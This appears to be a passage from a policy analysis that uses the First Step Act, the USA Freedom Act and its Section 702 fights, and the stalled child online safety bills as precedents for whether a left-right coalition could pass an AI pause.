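The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act* page listed 63,520 releases under the law earlier in 2026, and by December the total had passed 68,000. Judges had granted 4,166 sentence reductions under the crack provision, equal to about 2 percent of the federal prison population in 2017. The page also listed 4,984 compassionate releases and similar reductions, mainly for prisoners who are old, ill or in other exceptional circumstances.

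The number of releases makes the change sound larger than it was, because nearly all federal prisoners leave eventually and many of these people left only some months early. Criminal Legal News reported on a study by the data scientist Avinash Bhati for the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. The study found that people released under the Act in 2023 had served an average of 82.1 percent of their sentences, compared with 89.7 percent for similar people released before the Act. On a five-year sentence, that is a difference of about five months.

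A large effect is also hard to find in the total prison population. Hopwood gives the federal count as 24,640 in 1980 and 185,617 in 2017. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) puts it at 154,093 at the end of 2024, about a sixth lower than in 2017. But The Sentencing Project (2023) points out that the decline began in 2014, four years before the Act. The count had fallen to 151,283 by the end of 2020, during the pandemic, and was slightly higher four years later. The Act has probably kept the population lower than it would otherwise have been, but it has not produced a steady fall.

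The Act reaches an even smaller share of prisoners nationwide, because most are in state prisons, which its sentencing rules and time credits do not cover. Figures quoted in BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026) imply about 1.02 million state prisoners in 2022. The federal system held 158,637 people at the end of that year, about 13 percent of the combined total. Only about half of federal prisoners were eligible for time credits in February 2026, when the Bureau counted 78,973, according to BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026).

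### Reoffending

Supporters often cite the low reoffending rate among people released under the Act. The Sentencing Project reports that nearly nine in ten have not been rearrested or returned to prison, compared with a usual federal reoffending rate of 43 percent. GAO puts the usual rate at about 45 percent within three years of release.

The Sentencing Project acknowledges that the two groups are not exactly comparable, and the gap between them exaggerates the Act's effect. Prisoners with low risk scores can use time credits much more easily, so they make up most of those who leave early with them. Those who left recently have also had less time to reoffend.

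Bhati tried to correct for both problems by estimating how often earlier prisoners with similar risk scores had reoffended over a similar period. For the 29,946 people released between 2020 and January 2023, Criminal Legal News gives a reoffending rate of 12.4 percent, against an estimated 19.8 percent for the earlier group. The difference is promising but much smaller than in the headline comparison. Bhati (2024) later extended the work to 44,673 releases, but he had no data on individuals and relied on assumptions about group totals. He did not present the work as an evaluation of the Act. The programmes may have helped people, or the people who qualified for release may have been safer in ways the risk scores missed.

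The government can't yet determine how much the First Step Act changed. According to GAO, the Justice Department had not reported all the results Congress asked for, partly because too little time had passed to measure reoffending. The department's reporting requirement then expired in 2025, and as of March 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's suggestion to extend it.

### Trouble in the prisons and the courts

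The Bureau has not always applied the time credits prisoners earned. GAO looked at 29,934 people who could have moved to a halfway house or home confinement between late March and the end of December 2024. For 21,190 (71 percent), the Bureau did not apply all their credits. Some moved late, and others were still in prison at the end of the year. But the Bureau applied credits toward supervised release in full for 98 percent of the people who could use them.

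Staff at all four prisons that GAO visited blamed a shortage of halfway-house beds, although officials at headquarters said there was no large national backlog. Staff also had too little time for the paperwork, and until October 2024 they planned transfers from a date that ignored credits a prisoner would still earn. BOP Reform, which campaigns on the subject, estimates that unused credits cost taxpayers about $93 million a year, but the figure is very uncertain because its range runs from $8 million to $313 million.

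Money has been another problem. The Act authorised $75 million a year for its first five years, but Trump's first budget after signing it set aside only $14 million specifically for the Act. Congress later increased funding, reserving at least $409 million for the Act's programmes in 2024. In May 2026 the Justice Department's inspector general reported "several significant issues" with the Bureau's use of $1.23 billion in First Step Act funds, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

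The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) has recently tried to do better, announcing in September 2026 a dedicated First Step Act office that reports to its director. Eren and Dershowitz (2026), in *First Step Act implementation tweaks get closer to the law’s intent*, welcome rule changes from that autumn that let prisoners earn credits in more situations, and describe the earlier interpretation as a severe limit on the law. That interpretation took nearly eight years to loosen, which suggests that an unenthusiastic or overstretched agency can weaken a statute considerably.

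The Supreme Court has also narrowed the Act. In 2021 it ruled unanimously that the crack provision does not cover people convicted of the lowest-level offences, which carried no mandatory minimum. In 2024 it ruled that any one of three kinds of criminal record disqualifies a defendant from the new safety valve. But in 2025 it gave the shorter gun penalties to some people whose old sentences courts had thrown out.

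The most important ruling was *Rutherford v. United States*, decided six to three in May 2026. Some judges had used compassionate release to help people serving sentences that Congress had since shortened. The Court held that the gap between an old sentence and the current penalty cannot justify such a release.

*A freed man faces life back in prison* (Whitehurst, 2026) describes Patrick Dewayne Smith, whom a judge released in 2024 after he had served 13 years of a life sentence for a nonviolent drug crime. Smith now works two jobs in Tennessee. The sentencing reform group FAMM says he is one of about a dozen people whom the ruling could send back to prison. He may spend the rest of his life there unless the president grants clemency.

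Smith's situation follows fairly directly from the 2018 bargain. If Congress had made the shorter sentences retroactive, people like him would not have needed compassionate release to avoid serving the old ones. Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026) argues that helping only future defendants makes no moral or logical sense. It may make political sense, though, because legislators can lower penalties without answering for the release of particular prisoners.

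### The missing second step

The First Step Act's name implied that more legislation would follow. In March 2019 Senator Cory Booker introduced a Next Step Act, and weeks later Trump announced plans for a Second Step Act to help former prisoners find work. Neither became law. In 2023 The Sentencing Project urged Congress to pass three more bipartisan bills, including the First Step Implementation Act. In November 2026 Eren and Dershowitz were still calling for legislation to fix the First Step Act's broader shortcomings.

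Dominguez (2026), in *One Bill Trump Is Likely to Support*, sees a good chance of an expansion of the First Step Act in 2027. He blames Democrats for neglecting the subject under President Biden. An issue with supporters in both parties plausibly risks such neglect, since neither party has to make it a priority. But Dominguez's forecast is an opinion about Trump's intentions, and little in the record since 2018 supports it.

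### A landmark law or a modest one?

The Bureau of Prisons calls the Act the most significant criminal justice reform in a generation. Hopwood, who supported it, describes it as "incredibly modest reform" that hardly touches mass incarceration in the federal system, but in the same passage he calls it the best federal reform bill of his lifetime. These judgements are compatible because Congress had mostly made federal punishment harsher from the 1980s onward, and its previous attempt to shorten sentences, in 2010, dealt mainly with crack and helped only future defendants.

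The Act does less well when judged as a major reform, starting with how far it changed policy. It left most mandatory minimums in place and took around five months off a typical five-year term. It also applied only to federal prisoners, who are roughly one in eight of the country's total. It did much more for a few thousand people with extreme sentences, some of whom went home instead of dying in prison, but they are a small minority.

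The Act also did not do heavy damage to any powerful interest. Sessions's Justice Department fought it, but prosecutors kept their power to choose charges and most of the severe penalties they could threaten. No large industry stood to lose its main business. The coalition overcame real resistance from law-and-order Republicans, but it did not have to defeat an opponent that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop the bill.

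The Act is strongest on permanence, because its sentencing changes have no expiry date and have survived two changes of party in the White House. It is also binding, although the 71 percent figure shows how far practice can fall short of a legal duty owed to people with little political influence.

By these standards, the First Step Act is a durable reform of moderate size. Prison reform met every condition for success that New America's researchers listed, and the president's son-in-law also worked for it inside the White House. Such a limited result under good conditions is a worse sign for other left-right coalitions than outright failure under bad conditions would be.

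## What did the USA Freedom Act win, and what did it leave alone?

The USA Freedom Act, which President Obama signed on June 2, 2015, stopped the National Security Agency (NSA) from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The surveillance coalition won this law within two years of a leak, whereas prison reformers needed decades to get a federal law. The coalition was defending personal liberty, a favourable subject for such alliances, and a legal deadline also helped.

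### The phone records programme

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after September 11, 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. From 2006 this court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) court, accepted a very broad reading of "relevant". The government argued that it could not know in advance which calls would lead to a terrorist, so it needed all the call records in order to search them.

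Large phone companies therefore sent the NSA their customers' call records every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst with a reasonable suspicion about one number could look up everyone in contact with it, then everyone in contact with those people, and then repeat the step once more. If each person is in touch with 100 others, three steps can reach a million people.

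In June 2013 journalists began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The first was a court order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records. Others described surveillance under a different law, Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners outside the US without a separate court order for each target. This surveillance also collects the messages of Americans who are in touch with those targets.

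Jim Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who had introduced the Patriot Act in 2001, said the agencies had gone far beyond what he intended. He wanted to put the phone records programme "out of business".

### The Amash–Conyers amendment

Seven weeks after the first leak, Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, both congressmen from Michigan, proposed an amendment to a defence bill. It would have limited Section 215 orders to the records of people under investigation. The Obama administration, the House leaders of both parties and the senior members of the Intelligence Committee opposed it. The NSA's director gave House members an emergency four-hour briefing to warn them about the amendment.

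The amendment lost by 205 votes to 217 on July 24, 2013. It would have passed if seven opponents had switched sides. Voting for it were 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats, while 134 Republicans and 83 Democrats voted against it. Most Democrats who voted went against their president, and about two in five Republicans went against their Speaker. Ron DeSantis and Tim Walz voted yes.

This vote is the clearest example in the history of these coalitions of the two wings opposing both leaderships. Members didn't split perfectly by ideology, since Michele Bachmann, a leading Tea Party Republican, voted no. Members who voted no had received 122 percent more campaign money from defence contractors than those who voted yes. That doesn't show the money changed votes, because contractors tend to give to members who already favour the security agencies.

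### From the first bill to the deadline

In October 2013 Sensenbrenner and Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, introduced the USA Freedom Act. The House Judiciary Committee approved a version unanimously the following May, but House leaders and the administration rewrote it before the floor vote. The dispute was over the definition of a "specific selection term", the name or number the government would have to give when it asked for records. The committee's definition covered a person, an entity or an account. The new one was open-ended, and privacy groups feared an agency could use it to request the records of a whole region. The House passed the weaker bill by 303 votes to 121. Amash, who had co-sponsored the original, voted against the rewrite.

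Leahy wrote a stronger version for the Senate. In November 2014, 58 senators voted to end debate on taking it up, two short of the 60 needed. Mitch McConnell had urged his fellow Republicans to block it. Rand Paul, one of the NSA's fiercest critics, also voted no, because the bill would have extended other parts of the Patriot Act.

In a case brought by the ACLU, a federal appeals court in New York ruled on May 7, 2015, that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The judges did not order the NSA to stop immediately because Congress was already debating the matter. Six days later, the House passed a new version of the USA Freedom Act by 338 votes to 88.

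Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015. McConnell, by then majority leader, wanted to renew it unchanged. On May 23 the House bill won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the number needed to end debate, but McConnell's two-month extension won only 45. Paul objected to shorter extensions, and the power lapsed. On June 2 the Senate passed the House bill by 67 votes to 32.

### How the sunset helped

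In November 2014, McConnell blocked a reform bill with a minority of the Senate. Only 41 senators were needed to protect the phone records programme, because the law would stay as it was if Congress did nothing. By the end of May 2015, doing nothing would have ended Section 215. To renew it unchanged, the programme's defenders needed a House majority, 60 senators and the president's signature, and they had none of these.

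A sunset helps only those who are willing to let the law expire. Paul and Amash plainly were, which made the threat believable. Senators who wanted to keep some form of the power had to choose between the House bill and nothing, and many who had voted to block reform in 2014 chose the House bill.

Supporters of an AI pause have no such deadline to use. AI companies don't need Congress to renew their permission to build more powerful systems, so congressional inaction favours them. A temporary pause would put the companies in Paul's position, since they would benefit if Congress let it expire.

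### What the Act changed

Under the Act, the phone companies keep the records. To get them, the government has to give the FISA court a specific selection term and show a reasonable suspicion that the term is linked to international terrorism. An order for continuing access lasts up to 180 days. It reaches two steps from the original number, a limit Obama had already imposed in 2014. The Act also requires specific selection terms for two other tools that agencies might have used for bulk collection.

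The changes to the court were smaller. Sensenbrenner had wanted an independent advocate to argue against the government. The final law instead set up a panel of at least five outside experts whom the court can consult on new legal questions, though the judges can decide they don't need one. The government must also publish the court's important rulings as far as secrecy allows.

Even under the narrower system, the NSA received more than 500 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, for 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the new system because phone companies had sent some records it had no right to receive. By early 2019 it had stopped using the system. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the system had cost $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

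The Act changed little about Section 702. It restricted the use of information collected under procedures that the FISA court later found deficient, but collection continued as before, and so did searches of the data for information about Americans. The Act also left alone the surveillance that agencies carry out abroad under a 1981 presidential order.

### Why some allies voted no

Amash voted against the 2015 bill, as did Thomas Massie, a libertarian Republican from Kentucky. The bill renewed Section 215 until December 2019, along with powers to use roving wiretaps and monitor "lone wolf" suspects. Amash also argued that it gave large-scale collection a firmer legal basis, just after a court had ruled that the old programme had none. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, withdrew its support after the ruling because it thought Congress should now demand more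 reform.

Most of the 88 House members who voted no wanted a stronger bill. In the Senate, 30 of the 32 no votes came from Republicans, most of whom, including McConnell, thought the bill restricted the agencies too much. Paul voted no because he thought it restricted them too little. Bernie Sanders also voted no.

Those who held out had a reasonable case, since letting Section 215 expire would have ended more than bulk collection. But Congress might soon have restored the power. In November 2015 gunmen killed 130 people in Paris, which would have made it much harder to argue against doing so.

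### The 2020 lapse

The holdouts eventually got most of what they wanted on Section 215. After a short extension, it was due to expire on March 15, 2020. The House passed a renewal that month, but the Senate did not pass its own version until May. Democrat Ron Wyden and Republican Steve Daines proposed an amendment to stop agencies from collecting Americans' web browsing and search histories without a warrant. It won 59 votes, one short of the 60 it needed.

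Trump then threatened to veto the renewal. He was angry that the FBI had used a different part of FISA to surveil a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. House Republicans turned against the bill, which progressives already disliked, and Democratic leaders cancelled the vote. The law went back to its narrower pre-Patriot Act form, although the FBI could keep using the wider power in investigations that had already begun.

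Blocking a bill in 2020 therefore took away more surveillance power than passing one had in 2015. The coalition doesn't deserve all the credit, since Trump's grievance swayed the Republican votes. The NSA had also given up the phone records system by then, so the agencies had less reason to fight for the law.

### The fight over Section 702

Section 702 matters far more to the agencies. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025 and cites a government claim that the programme informs more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefings. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant, and the coalition has spent more than a decade trying to require one.

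It has come close in the House several times:

| House vote | Republicans for and against | Democrats for and against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit phone records collection, 2013 | 94–134 | 111–83 | 205–217 |
| Deny money for warrantless searches, 2014 | 135–94 | 158–29 | 293–123 |
| USA Freedom Act, 2015 | 196–47 | 142–41 | 338–88 |
| Require a warrant for searches, 2024 | 128–86 | 84–126 | 212–212 |

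Congress left the 2014 amendment out of the final spending law, although the House had passed it by a wide margin. The House passed a similar amendment in 2015 but rejected it in 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. As with the Pentagon campaign, the coalition quickly lost votes because of fear of terrorism.

The 2024 amendment, from Arizona Republican Andy Biggs, failed on a tied vote. Most Republicans voted for the limit and most Democrats against it, the reverse of 2013. Republicans had come to distrust the FBI over its investigations of Trump, while Democrats were being asked to restrain an administration of their own party. The coalition's two wings had stayed fairly steady, but other members' votes depended a lot on which party controlled the government.

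Congress then renewed Section 702 without a warrant requirement, but it put the FBI's internal rules for approving searches into law. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though much of that drop came before the 2024 law. To win over Republican holdouts, House leaders had shortened the renewal from five years to two, so the power would expire on April 20, 2026 (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*, 2026). The shorter renewal was probably the most useful part of the deal for the coalition.

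### The 2026 renewal

Trump asked for an 18-month renewal with no changes. Early on April 17, the House rejected a five-year version that would have let only FBI lawyers approve searches for Americans. Then about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block the 18-month version, according to Cappelletti and Mascaro (2026), in *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*. Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, described the two defeats as embarrassing for Republican leaders, who believed they had a deal with the holdouts. Congress instead passed a ten-day extension.

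At the end of April the House passed a longer renewal with modest changes. According to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), the bill required a written justification for every search and allowed up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse, but it did not require a warrant. It had no chance in the Senate because Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency. Congress passed a 45-day extension instead.

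Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgage policy, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally defended Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was in line for the job. Seven Republican senators voted to block debate on a bipartisan renewal (Bullis, 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*).

On June 11 the House rejected a further extension by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) counted seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against. Some of the 19 simply preferred a three-year deal in the Senate, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse*, so Massie was too generous when he said they had withheld their votes to protect constitutional rights (quoted in DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy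 Powers*, 2026). On the left, Pramila Jayapal promised to keep voting no until Congress required a warrant, and argued that a warrant requirement would pass if Republican leaders allowed a vote, Townhall (2026) reported.

The Democrats' objection to Pulte decided this vote, not the privacy coalition. House leaders had used suspension of the rules, as NOTUS's *House Fails to Pass Short-Term FISA Extension as Pulte Fight Drags On* explained, so the bill needed 278 of the 416 votes cast. It would have had only 217 even if all 19 Republican opponents had voted yes. A less provocative appointment might have saved the bill. In April, by contrast, the Republican dissenters were decisive because most Democrats were opposed and the Speaker's majority was slim.

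Section 702 expired on June 12, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations stay valid until they run out. The FISA court approved the latest ones on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would hardly be feasible for 350,000 targets.

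The sunset therefore put less pressure on the agencies than the one in 2015, when the phone records programme stopped as soon as the law lapsed. The executive branch may also try to get round the March deadline. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

The November elections improved the coalition's prospects. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of Section 702, wanted to renew it before the new Congress met because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Some members hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter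 against this plan from 27 groups, including the ACLU. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. By mid-November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and the coalition still had not won a warrant requirement.

### Was it a major reform?

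The USA Freedom Act was binding, and its main achievement, ending the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records under Section 215, has lasted. This was a large change to that programme but a small one to American surveillance as a whole, because the government kept its access to the content of messages under Section 702, and the phone records had never included content.

The agencies also lost little under the Act. In 2014 the oversight board found no case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, and Obama had proposed moving the records out of the NSA's hands more than a year before he signed the law. Large technology companies lobbied for reform because the leaks had damaged their reputation with foreign customers. Some of the same companies would oppose an AI pause.

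The Act therefore falls short of the standard for a major reform, both in scope and in the burden it imposed. It ended a programme that the intelligence agencies could do without. The coalition has won House votes on the programme the agencies say they need and has delayed its renewals, but in more than a decade it has not put a warrant requirement into law.

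## Why have popular child online safety bills stalled in Congress?

The child online safety bills are the closest of the three precedents to an AI pause, because they would regulate large technology companies, including Meta and Google, that also build advanced AI. About three quarters of the Senate has co-sponsored the best-known bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), but Congress has never enacted it. KOSA is also a test of Dagan and Teles's prediction that left-right coalitions would not work for new regulation.

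### The duty of care

Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican senator from Tennessee, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced KOSA in February 2022. A few months earlier, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked company research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Much of the bill lists settings that platforms would have to offer users under 17. For example, children and parents could turn off infinite scroll and autoplay and opt out of algorithmic recommendations (CT Mirror, 2026).

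The central provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to users. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the Senate bill applies this duty to the design of a platform's features. The harms include sexual exploitation, drug sales, eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. Depression and anxiety also count if their symptoms are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use.

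A company can comply with a rule about settings by adding them, but it can't be as sure that it has met a duty of care. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could later argue that a careful company would have designed a feature differently. Supporters want this uncertainty because it gives companies a reason to look for dangers in their own products. Opponents think it will make companies remove anything that might get them into trouble.

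KOSA's supporters fit the left-right pattern fairly well. *Child Safety Advocates Push Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety Act*, from the evangelical group Focus on the Family's Daily Citizen, presents the bill as a way to help parents protect their children from sexual exploitation and addiction. Many progressives see it as a way to hold large companies accountable for their products. Bereaved parents have been its most persistent lobbyists. One of them, Maurine Molak of Texas, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after being bullied online, has flown to Washington more than 20 times.

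The bill also has more support from party leaders than such causes usually get. John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, joined in reintroducing it, according to the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group.

### The 2024 vote

The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 on July 30, 2024, along with a children's privacy bill, COPPA 2.0. Lauren Feiner reported in The Verge that the two bills passed as an amendment to an unrelated bill, the Eliminate Useless Reports Act. Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden, who had all fought to limit NSA surveillance, voted no.

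The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version of the bill in September. But with weeks left in the session, House leaders had mostly avoided saying whether they would allow a floor vote, according to The Hill's *Senators Ramp up Pressure on House to Pass Online Safety, Privacy Package* (2024). Speaker Mike Johnson said he had to be sure the duty of care would not lead to free speech violations, and reportedly called the bill "overbroad".

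Supporters tried one last time in December. Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, then the owner and chief executive of the social network X, endorsed the bill, as did many allies of President-elect Trump, according to Biometric Update's *Bipartisan push heats up to salvage kids’ privacy bill*. Johnson still did not schedule a vote, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Two bills in 2026

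House Republicans then wrote their own version. By March 2026 they had tried at least three times in two years to satisfy their own members and prepare the bill for lawsuits, according to The Washington Times (2026), and House Democrats had opposed each attempt. On March 5 the Energy and Commerce Committee voted along party lines to approve the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package that includes a version of KOSA.

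Democrats objected mainly that the bill would preempt, or override, too many state protections and put too little in their place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). Critics also disliked that platforms would have to protect only users they knew were minors or whose age they had deliberately ignored.

On June 22 the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, announced a compromise. It let states keep stricter laws, added a version of COPPA 2.0, and made platforms responsible for what they should have known about a user's age, but it did not restore the duty of care.

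The House passed the compromise a week later by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It did so under suspension of the rules, which requires two-thirds of those voting, or 256 in this case, so the bill had 11 votes to spare. Democrats disagreed about whether to accept it. Ted Lieu of California called it a good first step and told Politico, in *Kids safety package wins House approval*, "It’s not how I would write the bill. But we’re not in the majority." Connecticut, Blumenthal's home state, has five House members, all Democrats, and only one voted yes.

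Blackburn and Blumenthal called the House bill "dead on arrival". On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved their version by voice vote. But the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records a 15–13 party-line vote that day on a bill to make pornography sites check users' ages.

Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the two chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn. They still had no consensus on October 9. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described hopes for a compromise package in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted to add a minimum age for social media, which the two sides would also have to negotiate. Bills that have not passed both chambers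 by January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

### The same aim, different obligations

The two bills have a name and a purpose in common, and many of the same settings for young users. The main differences are in what companies would have to do:

| | Senate KOSA | House KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in designing features, to prevent and mitigate harm | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures that address harm |
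| Harms covered | The four in the House bill, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and some depression and anxiety | Severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling; financial deception |
| Knowledge of a user's age | What the company knows, or what the circumstances fairly imply | What the company knows or should have known |
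| State laws | States may go further | States may go further |
| AI chatbots | In separate Senate bills | In the same package |

Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few dieting videos and a platform's recommendation system then fills her feed with more extreme ones. Under the Senate bill, the FTC could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care in designing that system. The House bill's list of harms does not include eating disorders. The bill would require the platform to let her opt out of personalised recommendations, but if she left them on, the company would probably have met its obligation.

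Senators and House members can therefore all say they voted to protect children online without agreeing on when a company has broken the law. The 91 Senate votes in 2024 were for a specific text and weren't merely symbolic, but the House later voted for a considerably weaker one. Treating the two votes as evidence of a single consensus exaggerates how close Congress is to passing a law.

Rules for chatbots have been less contentious. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes the rules the House passed. A chatbot talking to a minor could not claim to be a licensed professional. It would have to disclose that it is not a person, give details of a crisis line, and suggest a break after three hours. Its provider would also need policies on violence, sexual exploitation and drugs.

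The Senate committee put its chatbot rules in other bills, which it also approved by voice vote on August 5. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for a teenager to open an account and make companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging suicidal thoughts. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and address how long chatbots may store what minors tell them. These bills regulate how companies offer chatbots to children but do not limit how powerful the underlying AI can be.

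### Lobbying and the House leadership

House Republican leaders most directly caused the stall by declining to hold a vote in 2024 and opposing the duty of care in 2026. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026) identified disagreements between House and Senate Republicans as the main threat to the legislation.

This counts partly against Dagan and Teles's prediction. Nearly every Republican senator voted in 2024 to put new obligations on some very rich companies, so belief in free markets was a weaker barrier than predicted. But the small group of Republicans who controlled the House floor could still stop the bill.

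Many supporters blame company lobbying. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, has lobbied against KOSA, according to The Washington Times (2026). NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta and Google, dislikes both bills but prefers the House bill. An industry source quoted in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) said companies were more used to the House bill's "reasonable" standard than to a duty of care.

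The industry is divided, though. X and Apple have endorsed the Senate bill, and so has OpenAI, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a release from Blackburn's office. The bill would probably burden them little. Yaccarino told senators in January 2024 that teenagers made up less than 1 percent of X's daily users in the US, and the bill is not mainly about phones or chatbots. This resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, because these companies can support a moral cause whose heaviest burden would fall on Meta.

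Lobbying can't be the whole explanation for the stall either, because the platforms don't seem able to dictate terms to the House. In June the House gave up its broad override of state laws and accepted a tougher test for knowing a user's age, and both changes were bad for the platforms. The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* credits bereaved parents with a pivotal role in those negotiations.

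Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the leaders' willingness to oppose a duty of care despite growing public anger at technology companies shows how extreme the provision is. It could just as well show that they value the industry's goodwill. Both reasons may apply, since a Speaker can sincerely hold a view that also suits donors, and which mattered more is not clear from the public record.

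### Preemption and the White House

Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, considers the preemption dispute between the two bills resolved, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, does not. She said the House text would have prevented landmark social media cases in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

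The bill's text gives Cantwell's claim limited support. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) says the bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, and would expressly preserve state laws on contracts, product liability and torts (wrongs for which people can sue). A company might still tell a jury that it acted reasonably because it followed the federal rules, which would make a lawsuit harder to win but not impossible.

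Preemption returned to the negotiations when Blackburn proposed that the White House back KOSA in exchange for Congress overriding some state AI laws. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child safety groups disliked the idea and that White House factions disagreed over how far the override should go. On July 20 Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, but gave no final endorsement, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026). The First Step Act had also faced a reluctant Republican leader until Trump pressed for a vote.

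Social media companies recently lost cases over harm to children in New Mexico and California, and states keep passing their own laws, so advocates can reasonably prefer no federal law to one that might weaken those lawsuits. The companies prefer to have no federal duty of care. Unlike in 2015, when the phone records programme was due to expire, Congress faces no deadline, so neither side has to accept the other's bill.

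The Senate calendar makes passage even harder. Withrow thought in August that Thune might not hold a floor vote because ending debate takes so much time. With about 75 co-sponsors, KOSA should easily get 60 votes, but the House had already refused to accept it.

### The free speech case

Opponents of KOSA argue that a platform can't know which lawful posts will make a particular child depressed or anxious. They say the easiest way to avoid large penalties for guessing wrong would be to hide whole subjects. A company worried about eating disorders might remove advice on healthy eating as well as posts that glorify starvation. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says the bill would "create incentives for censorship".

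The objection appeals to both left and right because either side may control the agency that decides what counts as reasonable care. Some LGBTQ advocates fear that officials would treat material about being gay as harmful, while some conservatives fear the same for posts opposing abortion. The ACLU and EFF oppose the Senate bill, and the Washington Examiner's *A last-ditch effort to enact online censorship* (2026) attacked it from the right. Some of the people and groups that led the left-right campaign against surveillance are therefore now in a left-right coalition against KOSA.

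Blumenthal replies that the bill deals with design and would not let anyone sue over content. He and Blackburn have also narrowed it several times. After critics warned that state attorneys general might use the duty of care for political ends, the two senators left its enforcement to the FTC alone in February 2024. Several LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition.

His answer works better for features like autoplay than for recommendation systems. Autoplay keeps children watching regardless of what the videos are about, so a rule against it need not involve content. But a recommendation system selects content, so to decide whether one contributed to an eating disorder, the FTC would have to look at what it had recommended.

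Courts might make a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Some courts have found that certain limits on design features do not restrict speech. A well-drafted duty of care could survive in part, but this isn't guaranteed. Fortune (2026) reported in March on a federal court ruling that cast doubt on whether such child safety laws would survive a constitutional challenge.

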